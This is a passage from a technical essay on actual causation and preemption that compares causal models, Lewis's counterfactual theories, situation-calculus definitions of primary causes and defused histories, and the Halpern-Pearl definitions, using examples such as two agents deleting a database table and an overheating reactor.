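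Adding the steps solves the problem for late preemption. The equation SB = DB and not SA shows that A's success blocked B's, while B's command did not depend on A. But the same steps do not help with the watchdog, where SA = DA and SB = not DA. These are the scheduler's equations for TA and TB with the variables renamed. Lee and Bareinboim accept this and describe early preemption as structurally a switch.

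There are two suggested ways to recover the usual judgment that the preempting action was the cause. One is to define the outcome so that it specifies whose action brought it about. The other uses the legal doctrine of *novus actus interveniens*, under which a voluntary act by someone else breaks the causal chain. The modeler marks B as an agent who makes choices, cuts the link from A's command to B's choice, and fixes that choice at its actual value. B then stays idle when we remove A's command, and the table survives.

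The legal doctrine suits a human colleague who sees A's command and decides to hold back, but it suits an automatic watchdog poorly, because the watchdog's inaction is a mechanical consequence of A's command. A's command still seems to have caused the loss in the watchdog case, presumably because it did the deleting, whereas the scheduler only determined what would do it. Neither set of equations represents this difference.

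The philosopher Ned Hall has called it "plainly silly" to make causation relative to a model. Lee and Bareinboim reply with Halpern's argument that disputes about causes are really disputes about models. This reply works well for late preemption, where investigators can use a log to settle whether SB belongs in the model and what its value was. It is less satisfying for the watchdog and the scheduler, because two investigators could agree on every equation and still want different verdicts.

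### A file server with three policies

How the outcome is described can change the structure too. In Lee and Bareinboim's example, Alice and Bob each send a file to a server, and the outcome is what the server finally stores. Alice's file arrives first. Under a lock policy the server keeps the first file, under an overwrite policy it keeps the last, and under a merge policy it keeps both.

| Policy | Both send | Without Alice | Without Bob | But-for causes |
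|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lock | Alice's file | Bob's file | Alice's file | Alice |
| Overwrite | Bob's file | Bob's file | Alice's file | Bob |
| Merge | Both files | Bob's file | Alice's file | Alice and Bob |
| Any policy, if the outcome is only that some file is stored | Yes | Yes | Yes | Neither |

The lock policy parallels the standard case of preemption, with Alice's file corresponding to Suzy's rock. Yet the plain but-for test gives the right answer here, because the server would have stored something different without Alice. The overwrite policy reverses the roles, so the earlier event is not always the cause. Lee and Bareinboim note that this pattern is most natural in digital systems, since Billy's rock cannot restore a bottle that Suzy has already broken.

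In the last row, the investigator asks only whether the server stored anything. All three policies then have the equation for overdetermination, so the but-for test finds no cause. The server and the files are unchanged, but the outcome variable records less of the result.

The test succeeds in the first three rows because Alice's file and Bob's differ in content. Deleting a table has the same result whoever does it. The modeler could give Gone the values "by A", "by B" and "no", and A's command would then pass the test even in the watchdog case, since removing it changes "by A" to "by B". But an outcome called "deleted by A" already states who caused the deletion, which the test was supposed to determine. Liu and Belle's complaint about variables that specify whose action achieved the goal applies even more strongly here.

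### Lewis's chains of dependence

David Lewis's first solution, in his 1973 paper *Causation*, keeps the original outcome and applies the but-for test several times. Collins, in *Counterfactuals, Causation, and Preemption*, traces the problem of preemption to the fact that counterfactual dependence is not transitive. An outcome can depend on a step, and the step on an action, without the outcome depending on the action. Lewis therefore defined a causal chain as a finite sequence of actual events in which each depends on the one before, and held that one event causes another if such a chain leads from the first to the second.

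To apply this to the watchdog, we need a more detailed timeline. A issues its command at 10:00:00. The watchdog checks for a command at 10:00:01, finds one and stands down. The table disappears at 10:00:05. The useful intermediate step is A's deletion being in progress at 10:00:03:

- If A had not issued the command, its deletion would not have been in progress at 10:00:03.
- If its deletion had not been in progress at 10:00:03, the table would have survived, because the watchdog had already stood down.

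The two dependences form a chain, so A's command caused the loss. The causal model gives the same result if SA represents the intermediate step. Setting SA to 0 leaves DA at 1, so DB and SB stay at 0 and Gone becomes 0. No such chain starts from the watchdog, which did nothing after 10:00:01 that could have led to the loss.

The second dependence holds only if we do not reason backward from the deletion not being in progress to the conclusion that A had not issued the command, and that the watchdog would therefore have acted. Lewis excludes such "backtracking" and normally holds the past fixed until just before the event in question. An intervention also excludes it, since setting SA to 0 does not change the variables upstream of SA.

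The chain also depends on what the watchdog monitors. If it checks whether the table still exists, rather than whether A has issued a command, its equation is DB = not SA. Setting SA to 0 then makes DB and SB equal 1, and Gone stays at 1. This watchdog never stands down before the outcome occurs, because it stands down only when the table disappears.

The chain fails in late preemption for the same reason. B's command is due at 10:01 regardless, so setting SA to 0 makes SB 1 and leaves Gone at 1. Gone therefore does not depend even on A's successful deletion, let alone on A's command. A more detailed timeline would not help, because B's command would still be coming at every step before the loss. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy similarly notes that the bottle would have shattered even if Suzy's rock had not been there in mid-flight.

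Lewis's solution also counts some things as causes that most people would not. Under it, the scheduler's redirection is a cause of the loss, since TA depends on R and Gone depends on TA. The equations are the same as the watchdog's, so the solution must give the same result in both cases. It also makes causation transitive. In an example of Hall's that the encyclopedia describes, a boulder rolls toward a hiker, who sees it, ducks and walks on. The hiker ducked because of the boulder and could walk on because of ducking, so the boulder counts as a cause of the hiker's walking on.

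Lewis accepted this result. He thought people resist it because they confuse what boulders generally do to hikers with what this boulder did. His reply is consistent, but accepting it means giving up a fairly firm judgment for a method that works only when the backup stops early enough.

### Describing the outcome more precisely

Late preemption usually leaves a difference in timing, so A's command passes the but-for test if the outcome is defined as the loss of the table at 10:00. B's command still fails it. Philosophers call an event fragile if any change in when or how it happened would make it a different event. One proposal is to treat every outcome as fragile.

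Hitchcock models a double poisoning in which a victim drinks coffee at noon that contains a fast poison from Assassin and a slow one from Badgirl. The fast poison kills within an hour, and the slow one takes between one and two hours. The variables A and B represent the two poisonings. A single variable for whether the victim dies would give the same model as overdetermination, so Hitchcock uses D1 for being dead at 1:00 and D2 for being dead at 2:00.

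- D1 = A
- D2 = B or D1

Removing the fast poison changes D1 but not D2, and removing the slow poison changes neither. The but-for test now gives different results for the poisoners, but it still does not identify Assassin's poison as a cause of the victim's being dead at 2:00. Hitchcock wants to count it as a cause of that too, which requires more than the but-for test.

Lewis rejected fragile outcomes as a general policy, partly because we ordinarily say that a postponed seminar is the same seminar, held later. A more serious problem is that anything affecting the time or manner of an outcome becomes one of its causes. In his example, a poison kills more slowly and painfully on a full stomach, and the victim has eaten pudding. Without the pudding, the victim would have died a different death, so the pudding counts as a cause of the actual one. Likewise, if the analyst's query at 9:55 slowed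 the server and delayed the loss of the table by two seconds, the query would count as a cause of the loss.

Specifying exactly when the outcome occurred does not even solve every case of late preemption. Collins, Hall and Paul's *Counterfactuals and Causation* describes two signals traveling toward the same neuron. The first to arrive makes the neuron fire, but it has also slowed the other signal down. Without the first signal, the second would have arrived exactly when the first did. The neuron would have fired at the same time and in the same way, so no description of the firing, however detailed, makes it depend on the signal that caused it.

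Some philosophers still defend extreme fragility. Zolotarev (2026) responds to one such defense in *A Critical Reply to Williamson's "Fragility, Influence, and Intrinsicality"*. He argues that spurious causes are a bigger problem for extreme fragility than for Lewis's original theory, and that extreme fragility doesn't adequately handle late preemption anyway.

### Causation as influence

Lewis returned to timing and manner in *Causation As Influence* (2000), but compared many small changes instead of removing the cause. An alteration of an event is a version of it, or a close alternative, that differs slightly in when or how it happens. Goh (2020) gives the example of a vase that shatters a millisecond later and into more pieces. One event influences another if a substantial range of alterations to the first, none of them too distant, would have produced different alterations of the second.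 Lewis defines causation as a chain of such influences.

The following table applies this to the two deletion commands, assuming that a successful command takes effect at once.

| Alteration | Time at which the table disappears |
|---|---|
| None | 10:00:00 |
| A acts 20 seconds earlier | 9:59:40 |
| A acts 20 seconds later | 10:00:20 |
| B acts 20 seconds earlier | 10:00:00 |
| B acts 20 seconds later | 10:00:00 |
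| B acts two minutes earlier | 9:59:00 |

Small changes to A's command change when the table is lost, while small changes to B's do not. This is the right result for late preemption, and it holds even if the table is lost in every replay.

The last row shows a problem that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also raises for Billy's throw. If B had acted two minutes earlier, the table would have disappeared earlier, so B's command has some influence too. Lewis has to say that this alteration is too distant to count. But moving A's command by two minutes would be an equally large change, and Lewis needs a principled way to decide which alterations are too distant.

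Influence also handles a kind of preemption in which nothing interrupts the backup. A major and a sergeant shout "Advance!" at the same moment, and the soldiers, who obey the higher rank, advance. Both orders reach them, so timing can't identify the cause. The major's order is the cause because a different order from him would have changed what the soldiers did, while a different order from the sergeant would not have.

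This solution works only if the cause could have been different. In a similar case that Collins discusses, the first spell cast on any day determines what happens at midnight. Merlin casts a spell at noon to turn a prince into a frog, and Morgana casts the same spell at six. Changing Merlin's spell would change the prince's fate. But suppose Merlin knows only this spell and can cast it only at noon. Then there are no alterations to consider, but his spell is still the cause.

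Other counterexamples use a backup that would have produced the outcome at the same time and in the same way. Lewis can sometimes answer these by finding a chain of influence through intermediate steps. Jovanović (2025), in *Frankfurt style counterexamples to influence theory of causation*, finds a counterexample by Hall more convincing than one by Jonathan Schaffer because Hall's scenario lacks the pattern needed for such a chain.

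The problem of spurious causes also remains. The encyclopedia cites an example from Jonathan Bennett in which rain in December delays a forest fire from January to February. The rain influences when and how the forest burns, so on Lewis's theory it is a cause of the fire. Bennett thinks this conflicts with the commonsense view that the rain caused only the delay.

### How precise the question is

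Lee and Bareinboim reply that the complaint about spurious causes confuses how precisely a model can describe the outcome with how precisely the question describes it. Someone who asks why a bottle shattered usually wants to know why it shattered rather than staying whole. Every way of shattering then counts as the same outcome, so a factor that affected only how the bottle shattered is not a cause of that outcome.

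This explains Bennett's judgment well. The December rain explains why the forest burned in February rather than January, but not why it burned at all, because a fire in either month counts as the same outcome for that question. Likewise, the pudding helps explain why the victim died slowly, but not why the victim died.

But the same reply means that precise descriptions help with preemption only when the timing is part of the question. If an export of the customer table was due at 10:00:30, A's command is a but-for cause of the failed export, since B's deletion at 10:01 would have come too late to stop the export. If the question is why the table is gone rather than still there, deletion at 10:00 and deletion at 10:01 count as the same outcome, and A's command fails the but-for test again.

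## Removing the backups as well

When A's command fails the but-for test because B would have deleted the table anyway, an obvious remedy is to remove B's command too. The table then survives, so the loss depended on the two commands together. But this requires the investigator to decide which events to remove, and to explain why A's command is the cause and B's only a backup.

Researchers who work with action histories deal with preemption in two stages. They first identify the cause by finding the action that made the outcome true, which takes no counterfactual reasoning. They then remove the cause and its backups to check that the outcome disappears.

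### The action that made the outcome true

Batusov and Soutchanski (2018), in *Situation Calculus Semantics for Actual Causality*, start from a principle they regard as self-evident. If an action changes the outcome from false to true, and no later action changes it back, then the action caused the outcome. Khan and Lespérance (2021), in *Knowing Why*, call this action the primary cause. An action a at time-stamp ts is the primary cause of an outcome φ in a history s if it meets these conditions:

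- a occurs in s at time-stamp ts.
- φ is false just before a.
- φ is true immediately after a and stays true to the end of s.

The primary cause is the action that immediately follows the last point in the history at which the outcome was false. A history has at most one such point, so there is never more than one primary cause. If the outcome was true all along, Batusov and Soutchanski attribute it to an unknowable cause in the initial situation.

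In the history with two deletion commands, Gone is false before deleteA and true from then on, including when deleteB occurs. The definition therefore gives the expected answer, that deleteA is the primary cause, without a replay.

It also handles outcomes that come and go. Khan and Soutchanski's *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Actual Root Causes* (2020) gives an example in which a hacker takes over a car through its wireless connection, and someone recovers the car. The car then drives to an intersection, where a second hacker takes it over using its key-fob signal. Finally, the first hacker attacks again. The outcome is that a hacker controls the car at the end. The key-fob attack is the primary cause, because the recovery undid the first attack and the car was already hacked when the last attack came. The car would still have ended up hacked without the key-fob attack.

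### The actions that led up to it

A primary cause usually depends on earlier actions. To find them, we replace the original outcome with a new one, namely that the primary cause is possible and would produce the original outcome. We then look for the primary cause of this new outcome in the earlier part of the history, and repeat until no action is responsible for the condition we have reached. The actions found this way are indirect causes. In the car example, the drive to the intersection is an indirect cause because the second hacker can attack only a car at the same intersection.

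Khan and Lespérance give a longer example. A robot is holding a block, B1, that is not fragile. It drops B1, quenches B1 (which makes it fragile), quenches another block, B2, picks up B1 and drops it again. The outcome is that B1 is broken. Working backward gives four causes:

1. The second drop (time-stamp 4) breaks B1, so it is the primary cause.
2. That drop breaks B1 only if the robot is holding B1 and B1 is fragile. Both conditions hold once the robot picks up B1 (time-stamp 3).
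3. The pickup leads to this only if the robot's gripper is empty and B1 is fragile. Both conditions hold once the robot quenches B1 (time-stamp 1).
4. The gripper is empty because of the first drop (time-stamp 0).

Quenching B2 contributes to none of these conditions, so it is not a cause.

Not every cause in the chain is a but-for cause. If we replace the first drop with a no-op, the robot is still holding B1 and can't pick it up again. If we then filter out the impossible pickup, the robot still quenches B1, and the final drop still breaks it. The first drop counts as a cause only because it allowed a pickup that would otherwise have been unnecessary. The repair in the earlier cooling-system example counts as a cause for the same reason.

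The chain also depends on facts that no action log contains. If B1 had been fragile from the start, the first drop would have broken it and been the only cause. Khan and Lespérance point out that an agent can know every action in a history and still not know which of them were causes. In their example, the agent finds out by testing whether B1 is made of glass.

### How much the order of actions decides

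Batusov and Soutchanski argue that their method distinguishes early preemption from a switch. The equations of a causal model could not do this for the watchdog and the scheduler. In their first example, an assassin poisons a victim's coffee while a backup assassin stands ready, and the victim drinks the coffee and dies. The drinking is the primary cause and the poisoning is an indirect cause. The causal chain includes no action by the backup, because the backup did nothing.

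In the paper's second example, an engineer flips a railway switch and a train takes the left track instead of the right. The tracks rejoin, and the train arrives as it would have anyway. Working backward from the arrival, we reach the moment when the train passed the fork. For the train to get through, the switch had to be either engaged or not engaged. That condition is always true, so no action made it true, and the flip is not a cause of the arrival.

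This result depends on how the modeler describes the fork. Batusov and Soutchanski use a single action for passing it, which is possible whatever the position of the switch. Suppose we instead describe the same railway with two actions, one for taking the left track, which requires an engaged switch, and one for taking the right track, which requires a disengaged one. The flip then makes the left-track action possible, so it becomes an indirect cause of the arrival. The method therefore separates the assassin from the switch only if the modeler has already decided that the train's two routes are versions of one action.

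The order of actions can also make overdetermination look like preemption. In Batusov and Soutchanski's version of the forest fire, either a dropped match or lightning is enough to start the fire. The chain contains the fire and whichever of the two events comes first in the history, but omits the other. When a story doesn't specify the order, they suggest trying every order that fits, which identifies both events as relevant.

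But sometimes the order is known and still shouldn't matter. In the earlier example of overdetermination, A flagged the table, then B did, and a cleanup job later deleted it. The job is the primary cause of the loss. It needed at least one flag, and A's flag met that condition first, so A's flag is an indirect cause and B's is not, even though either flag would have been enough.

Finally, the method leaves out actions that preserve an outcome after something else has produced it. Suppose A deletes the table, an administrator destroys the only archived copy, and a restore job then runs but has nothing to restore. A's deletion is the primary cause of the table being missing. The administrator's action is not in the chain because it came later, but without it the restore job would have brought the table back. Batusov and Soutchanski call such actions maintenance causes and analyze them separately.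 The example also seems to contradict Khan and Soutchanski's theorem that any action on which the outcome counterfactually depends belongs to the chain. Their proof sketch does not consider a later action, such as the restore job, that would have undone the outcome.

### From finding the cause to testing it

Liu and Belle find Batusov and Soutchanski's definition intuitively appealing but object that it is not counterfactual. It identifies the action that made the outcome true but does not specify what would have happened without that action.

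Khan and Soutchanski tried to supply the missing connection by removing, along with an action, every later action that its absence makes impossible. This works in a variant of the car example in which someone installs a security patch after recovering the car, and a hacker erases the patch after the key-fob attack. Erasing the patch requires control of the car, and the final wireless attack, which looks like a backup, requires an unpatched car. Without the key-fob attack, neither the erasure nor the final attack could have happened, so the car ends up safe.

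In the version without a patch, the final attack is a real backup and the car is hacked either way. Khan and Soutchanski's solution is to check whether the outcome was false just before the primary cause, ignoring everything from that point on. This check always succeeds because the definition of a primary cause already requires the outcome to be false at that point, so it provides no independent support for the definition.

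Khan and colleagues (2026) keep the later part of the history and remove only the backups. Their procedure has five steps:

1. Find the primary cause of the outcome.
2. Replace it with a no-op at the same clock time.
3. Look for a primary cause of the outcome in the new history. If there is one, it is a backup, which they call a preempted contributor.
4. Replace the backup with a no-op and return to step 3.
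5. Stop when there is no primary cause left. The result is the defused history.

With the two deletion commands, replacing deleteA makes deleteB the new primary cause. Replacing deleteB as well leaves two no-ops, and the table survives.

The procedure does not remove every action of the same kind as the cause. In the earlier history of a pipe that ruptures three times, the second rupture is the primary cause and the third is its backup. Replacing both gives this defused history:

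do([rup(P1), mRad(P1), fixP(P1), noOp, noOp], S0)

The original rupture remains, because the operator repaired its damage and it was never a backup for the final state.

Each step has at most one primary cause, so the investigator has no choices to make. A history with a primary cause therefore has exactly one defused version. The procedure also ends, since each step replaces one of a finite number of actions.

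However, the procedure can find only backups that acted. If B is a watchdog that stood down, the history contains deleteA and a no-op. Replacing deleteA saves the table, so the procedure ends after one round. A's command correctly passes the test, but the procedure never identifies the watchdog as a backup.

### Outcomes that build up over time

Khan and colleagues designed their procedure for quantities that change continuously, such as the temperature of the reactor core. With such quantities, the primary cause is harder to find because an action may start a process that produces the outcome only later, after several irrelevant actions have occurred.

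They use the term context for a condition that determines how fast the quantity changes. For example, a ruptured pipe combined with a failed cooling system is a context in which the core heats by 100 degrees per second. Only one context can hold at a time. The primary cause is then found by answering three questions:

1. During which interval between actions did the outcome become true for good?
2. Which context held during that interval?
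3. Which action brought about that context?

In the earlier timed example, the core starts at −50 degrees, the pipe ruptures at 5 seconds and the cooling system fails at 15. The core reaches the threshold of 1,000 degrees at 22 seconds, between the measurement and the repair. At that point the pipe was ruptured and the cooling system had failed. The cooling failure completed this context, so it is the primary cause. The measurement was the last action before the threshold was reached, but it had no effect on the heating.

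### What the theorem guarantees

Khan and colleagues' Theorem 7.7 states what happens in the defused history. Suppose that φ is a condition on one continuous quantity and that φ has a primary cause in the history s. Then s has a defused history s′. If none of the contexts for that quantity held in the initial situation, the following is also true:

not (φ holds at the end of s′ and s′ is executable)

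In other words, either the outcome fails in the defused history or at least one of the remaining actions has become impossible.

The condition on the initial situation is necessary because a process already running needs no action to start it. If the pipe had been ruptured from the beginning, the core would have reached 1,000 degrees after 30 seconds even if nobody had done anything, so replacing actions with no-ops could not have prevented this.

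The theorem follows almost directly from the procedure's stopping rule. Suppose the defused history is executable and the outcome still holds at the end. No context held at the start, so some action must have brought about the context that produced the outcome. That action would be a primary cause. But the procedure keeps replacing primary causes until none remain, so the supposition is false.

In the reactor example, a single no-op is enough. Without the cooling failure, the core heats by 35 degrees per second from the rupture onward and is at only 685 degrees by 26 seconds. The defused history is:

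do([rup(P1, 5), noOp(15), mRad(P1, 20), fixP(P1, 26)], S0)

The last entry in each action's parentheses is its clock time. Without the cooling failure, all the actions are possible and the temperature stays below 1,000 degrees. The cooling failure is therefore an ordinary but-for cause, and the paper's reactor example has no backup to remove.

### A reactor with a backup

The following variant, which is not from Khan and colleagues, does have one. The threshold is 600 degrees instead of 1,000, and the history ends with a second measurement at 26 seconds instead of the repair:

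do([rup(P1, 5), csFailure(P1, 15), mRad(P1, 20), mRad(P1, 26)], S0)

The procedure now takes two rounds:

1. The core reaches 600 degrees at 18 seconds, when the pipe is ruptured and the cooling system has failed. The cooling failure completed this context, so it is the primary cause, and a no-op replaces it.
2. The core now reaches 600 degrees at about 23.6 seconds and 685 degrees at 26 seconds. The context is a ruptured pipe with a working cooling system, which the rupture brought about. The rupture is the new primary cause, and a no-op replaces it too.

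The core then stays at −50 degrees, and the procedure ends. The backup it found occurred ten seconds before the cause. Khan and colleagues note that a backup cannot precede the cause when the outcome changes in a single step, because an earlier action that made the outcome true for good would itself have been the primary cause.

If we keep the repair at 26 seconds, the same two replacements follow, but the defused history is no longer executable because the operator can't repair a pipe that never ruptured. The theorem still holds, but only because it allows an impossible history. We have to leave out the repair to see that the core would have stayed cold.

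The procedure can also miss a backup when replacing a cause makes a later action impossible. Suppose A deletes the table and then files a receipt, which it can do only if its deletion succeeded. B issues its command afterward. Replacing A's deletion makes the receipt impossible. Khan and colleagues define primary causes only for executable histories, so the procedure stops there and never reaches B. The theorem's condition is met, even though B would have deleted the table. Khan and Soutchanski's rule of also removing actions that become impossible would fix this, because the receipt would be discarded and the search would continue to B.

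### Whether the rupture was preempted

Calling the rupture a preempted contributor is misleading. Khan and Lespérance describe preemption as a competition between two events in which the later one fails because the earlier one has already achieved the effect. The rupture was the earlier event. It had heated the core by 350 degrees before the cooling system failed, and it continued to contribute to the heating afterward.

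The plain but-for test makes the problem clearer. The following table applies it to the variant with a threshold of 600 degrees.

| Events replaced with no-ops | Heating | Temperature at 26 seconds | At least 600 degrees? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35 degrees per second from 5 s, 100 from 15 s | 1,400 | Yes |
| Cooling failure | 35 degrees per second from 5 s | 685 | Yes |
| Rupture | 55 degrees per second from 15 s | 555 | No |
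| Both | None | −50 | No |

The rupture is a but-for cause of the overheating, and the cooling failure is not. The procedure nevertheless classifies the cooling failure as the primary cause and the rupture as its backup. It would be more natural to say that the rupture was going to overheat the core anyway and the cooling failure made it overheat about 5.6 seconds sooner. An explanation of why the core was above 600 degrees at the last measurement should start with the rupture.

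With the original threshold of 1,000 degrees, both events are but-for causes, because the core would have been at 685 degrees without the cooling failure and at 555 without the rupture. Khan and colleagues agree that the rupture contributed to the temperature in that example and deny only that it was the primary cause.

Khan and Lespérance's definition of indirect causes, given earlier, suggests a better description. The cooling failure could complete the context of a ruptured pipe and failed cooling only because the pipe had already ruptured, so the rupture counts as an indirect cause of that context. In the variant, the rupture is both an indirect cause of the context that overheated the core and a backup that this context supposedly preempted. Khan and colleagues leave indirect causes of continuous outcomes for future work, so their account doesn't yet resolve the conflict.

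A preempted backup adds nothing to the outcome, like B's command to delete a missing table. To tell whether a supposed backup was preempted, an investigator has to check the record of what it did. Showing that it would have produced the outcome on its own is not enough.

### Why removal cannot rank the two agents

Even when the backup is real, the defused history does not show which event was the cause. Suppose one investigator believes that A's command caused the loss of the customer table and B's was the backup, while another believes the reverse. The first replaces A's command with a no-op and then B's, and the second does so in the opposite order. Both end up with two no-ops and an intact table, so each can claim that the result confirms their view.

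Removing only the supposed backup doesn't settle the dispute either. Whether we remove A's command or B's, the remaining command is then a but-for cause of the loss.

A's command ranks above B's only because it changed Gone from false to true. The investigator knew this from the definition of a primary cause before replacing anything. The replacements confirm that no other action in the log would have caused the loss, but they give no further reason to blame A rather than B.

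Khan and colleagues acknowledge this limitation, writing that their analysis "is not meant to be a proof of correctness". They give a deliberately bad definition that would also satisfy the theorem, in which the cause is the last action in the history that isn't a no-op. We replace that action with a no-op, then the one before it, and so on. Eventually only no-ops remain, and the outcome can't occur unless something was already producing it at the start. Under this definition, the repair of the pipe would be the cause of the original overheating, and B's command would be the cause of the missing table.

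The procedure is still useful for finding backups. If it ends after one replacement in an executable history, the primary cause is also a but-for cause. If it takes more, the later replacements show which other recorded actions could have produced the outcome, and in what order they would have taken over. To prevent another loss, an organization needs to know about both A's and B's commands, whichever one deleted the table this time.

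A test that favors A over B has to use some difference between their commands. In the recorded history, A's command had a table to delete and B's did not. The defused history contains neither command, so it lacks this difference.

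## Holding the backup's failure fixed

B's command failed because the table was already gone. If we hold that failure fixed and remove A's command, nothing deletes the table, so the loss depends on A's command after all. The same method doesn't show that the loss depends on B's command, because A's command succeeded and there is no failure to hold fixed.

Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl published a definition of actual cause based on this idea in 2001 and revised it in 2005. An investigator changes the candidate cause, holds some other variables fixed, and checks whether the outcome changes. Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, simplified the definition by letting the investigator hold variables only at their actual values.

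### The three conditions

Let X stand for one or more variables, x for their actual values and φ for the outcome. In the 2015 version, X = x is an actual cause of φ if it meets these conditions:

- AC1: X = x and φ both hold in the actual situation.
- AC2: There is a set W of other variables, with actual values w, and there are alternative values x′ for X, such that φ fails after the interventions X ← x′ and W ← w.
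- AC3: X is minimal, meaning that no smaller part of it meets AC1 and AC2.

When W, the set held fixed, is empty, AC2 is the ordinary but-for test, so any individual event that passes the but-for test is also a cause under this definition. AC3 excludes unnecessary events from a cause. Without it, if dropping a lit cigarette caused a fire, then dropping the cigarette and sneezing would also count as a cause. When a cause consists of several events, Halpern calls each of them part of a cause.

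The model of the two deletion commands has the equations SA = DA, SB = DB and not SA, and Gone = SA or SB. Both agents issue their commands, so SA = 1, SB = 0 and Gone = 1. To test A's command, we hold SB at 0 and set DA to 0, which makes SA 0. The original equation for SB would make SB 1, but the intervention has replaced that equation with SB = 0. Gone is therefore 0, and A's command is a cause of the loss.

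| Change | Held fixed | SA | SB | Gone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DA ← 0 | Nothing | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| DA ← 0 | SB = 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| DB ← 0 | Nothing | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| DB ← 0 | SB = 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| DB ← 0 | DA = 1, SA = 1, SB = 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

B's command is a cause only if the table survives when we set DB to 0 and hold some set of the other variables fixed. The table survives only if SA is 0, but DB has no influence on SA, which stays at 1 whether we hold SA at 1, hold DA at 1 or hold neither. Gone is therefore 1 under all eight sets we can hold fixed from DA, SA and SB.

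B's command is not part of a larger cause either. Setting DA and DB to 0 together saves the table, but changing DA is enough if we hold SB at 0, so the pair fails AC3. Any other combination that saves the table has to change DA or SA, and each of those is a cause by itself.

The definition also gives the expected answer for the watchdog. In that case DB = not DA, and we set DA to 0 while holding DB at its actual value of 0. This amounts to a replay that keeps the other agents' recorded actions. The familiar drawback is that the scheduler's redirection also counts as a cause, because it has the same equations.

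The result changes if the model leaves out SA and SB. With the single equation Gone = DA or DB, setting only one of DA and DB to 0 leaves Gone at 1. The table survives only if both are set to 0. The cause is therefore the pair DA = 1 and DB = 1, and each command is part of it. Liu and Belle's test on action histories identifies the same pair as the cause, because it also ignores which command came first.

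In cases of true overdetermination, Halpern considers it reasonable to count the two events together as the cause. This distinguishes a forest fire that either lightning or a match could have started alone from one that needed both, where each is a cause. He adds that what people ordinarily call causes often correspond to parts of causes in his sense.

### What changed from 2001 and 2005

The earlier versions let us hold variables at values they never had. To show that A's command was a cause, we could set DB to 0, as if B had issued no command, which would make the table depend on A. But we could equally set DA to 0 and make the table depend on B.

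The 2001 version needs a second part of AC2 to exclude B. With the candidate cause at its actual value and W at the chosen values, the outcome must still occur whichever of the remaining variables we reset to their actual values. A's command passes because, with DA = 1 and DB = 0, the table disappears whatever we reset. B's command fails because, with DB = 1 and DA = 0, resetting SB to its actual value of 0 prevents the table from disappearing.

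The 2001 version still counted as causes some events that did nothing. In the earlier example, one man loads a second man's gun, the second man does not shoot, and a third shoots and kills the prisoner. Under the 2001 version, we may suppose that the second man shot and the third did not. The death then depends on the loading, so the loading counts as a cause. The 2005 version requires the outcome to occur even if we set only some of the variables in W to their chosen values. If we stop the third man's shot and leave the second man's inaction as it was, the prisoner lives, so the loading no longer counts.

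The 2015 version needs no second part, because setting the candidate cause and everything in W to their actual values reproduces what happened, including the outcome.

Halpern proves that anything that is part of a cause under the 2015 version is a cause under both earlier versions. The reverse is false, and some of the extra causes the earlier versions allow are strange. Suppose a candidate wins an election by 17 votes to 2. The earlier versions count the two opposing votes as causes of the victory if a third candidate is on the ballot and gets no votes, but not if there are only two candidates. With a third candidate, they let us suppose that eight of the winner's supporters had voted for that candidate, giving 9–2–8. If one of the two opponents had also voted for the third candidate, the result would have been a tie. The 2015 version does not allow this supposition, because those eight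 people did not vote that way.

In another of Halpern's examples, two companies pollute a river and kill the fish. The first dumps 100 kilograms and the second dumps 60.

| Amount that kills the fish | Cause under the 2015 version | Causes under the earlier versions |
|---|---|---|
| 120 kg | Each company | Each company |
| 80 kg | First company | First company, and possibly the second |
| 50 kg | The two together | Each company |

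At 80 kilograms, the earlier verdict on the second company depends on what the first could have done. If the first could have dumped 50 kilograms, the second would have made the difference, so it is a cause. If the first could have dumped only 100 or nothing, the second is not a cause. It is odd that the second company's role depends on an amount nobody dumped. Halpern also notes that the second company should typically count as a contributor in law, but the 2015 version alone does not provide for that.

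### Freezing the failure or deleting the command

We can disable the backup either by deleting B's command (DB ← 0), as in the defused history and as the earlier versions allow, or by leaving the command in place and holding its failure fixed (SB ← 0). With either change, the table survives without A's command.

Deleting the command produces an ordinary history in which neither agent acts and the table remains. An engineer could stage this history on a copy of the database. Deletion also works in a model without variables for success and failure. But like the defused history, it treats the two commands alike, so the investigator has to decide beforehand which command was the backup or add a condition that excludes the backup.

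Freezing the failure avoids that decision, because SB = 0 is a fact about what happened and SA = 0 is not. But it creates a peculiar counterfactual situation in which B issues a valid command and the table exists, yet the command does nothing, for no reason that the model contains. To produce this situation, the engineer would have to interfere, perhaps by withdrawing B's permission for a minute. An action history has no entry for the failure that could be edited, because the failure is an effect of the situation rather than an action. Replacing deleteB with a no-op would remove the whole command.

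Freezing is the better method for deciding which agent deleted the table, since it uses the logged difference between the two commands. Deletion is more useful for deciding how to prevent another loss, because an organization can stop B from issuing commands but can't arrange for them to keep failing by luck.

### Why hold facts fixed at all?

Halpern and Pass (2025) admit in *Causality Without Causal Models* that fixing variables at their actual values seems somewhat ad hoc at first. They defend it as a way of isolating one route from a cause to an effect. In their example, gender affects a loan decision both through salary and through how reliable the lender thinks the applicant is. To find the effect that runs through salary, we change the applicant's gender while holding perceived reliability fixed.

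*A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (Urbaniak, Witty and colleagues, 2026) gives a starker lending case. A bank rejects every woman and checks the credit scores of men only. Alice, who has a low score, applies and is rejected. Her gender fails the but-for test, because a man with her score would also have been rejected. Her score fails as well, because the bank never looked at it. The credit check is a backup, like B's command, and Alice did not in fact fail it. If we hold that fixed and change her gender, she gets the loan, so her gender was a cause. No similar fact makes her score a cause.

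Halpern and Pass restate the approach without variables or equations. An event caused an outcome if both occurred and there is some fact such that, if the event had not occurred and the fact had still held, the outcome would not have occurred. The definition also includes a minimality condition like AC3. For the customer table, the fact is that B's command deleted nothing.

This version applies to any framework that gives counterfactuals a meaning. In Lewis's framework, for example, we check that the table survives in the closest worlds where A issues no command and B's command deletes nothing. The restated definition also covers causes that the original cannot express, such as somebody's belief or the fact that one of two things happened. Halpern and Pass prove that it agrees with the 2015 version in causal models, provided the facts we hold fixed are combinations of the form "this variable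 had this value and that variable had that value". They prove a similar result for possible worlds that match a causal model, but there they must also allow one restricted kind of "either–or" fact.

The restrictions affect which events count as causes. For instance, at least one of the two deletions failed (SA = 0 or SB = 0). If an investigator may hold that fact fixed in a causal model, they may do so by setting both variables to 0. The table then survives when DB is 0, so B's command counts as a cause.

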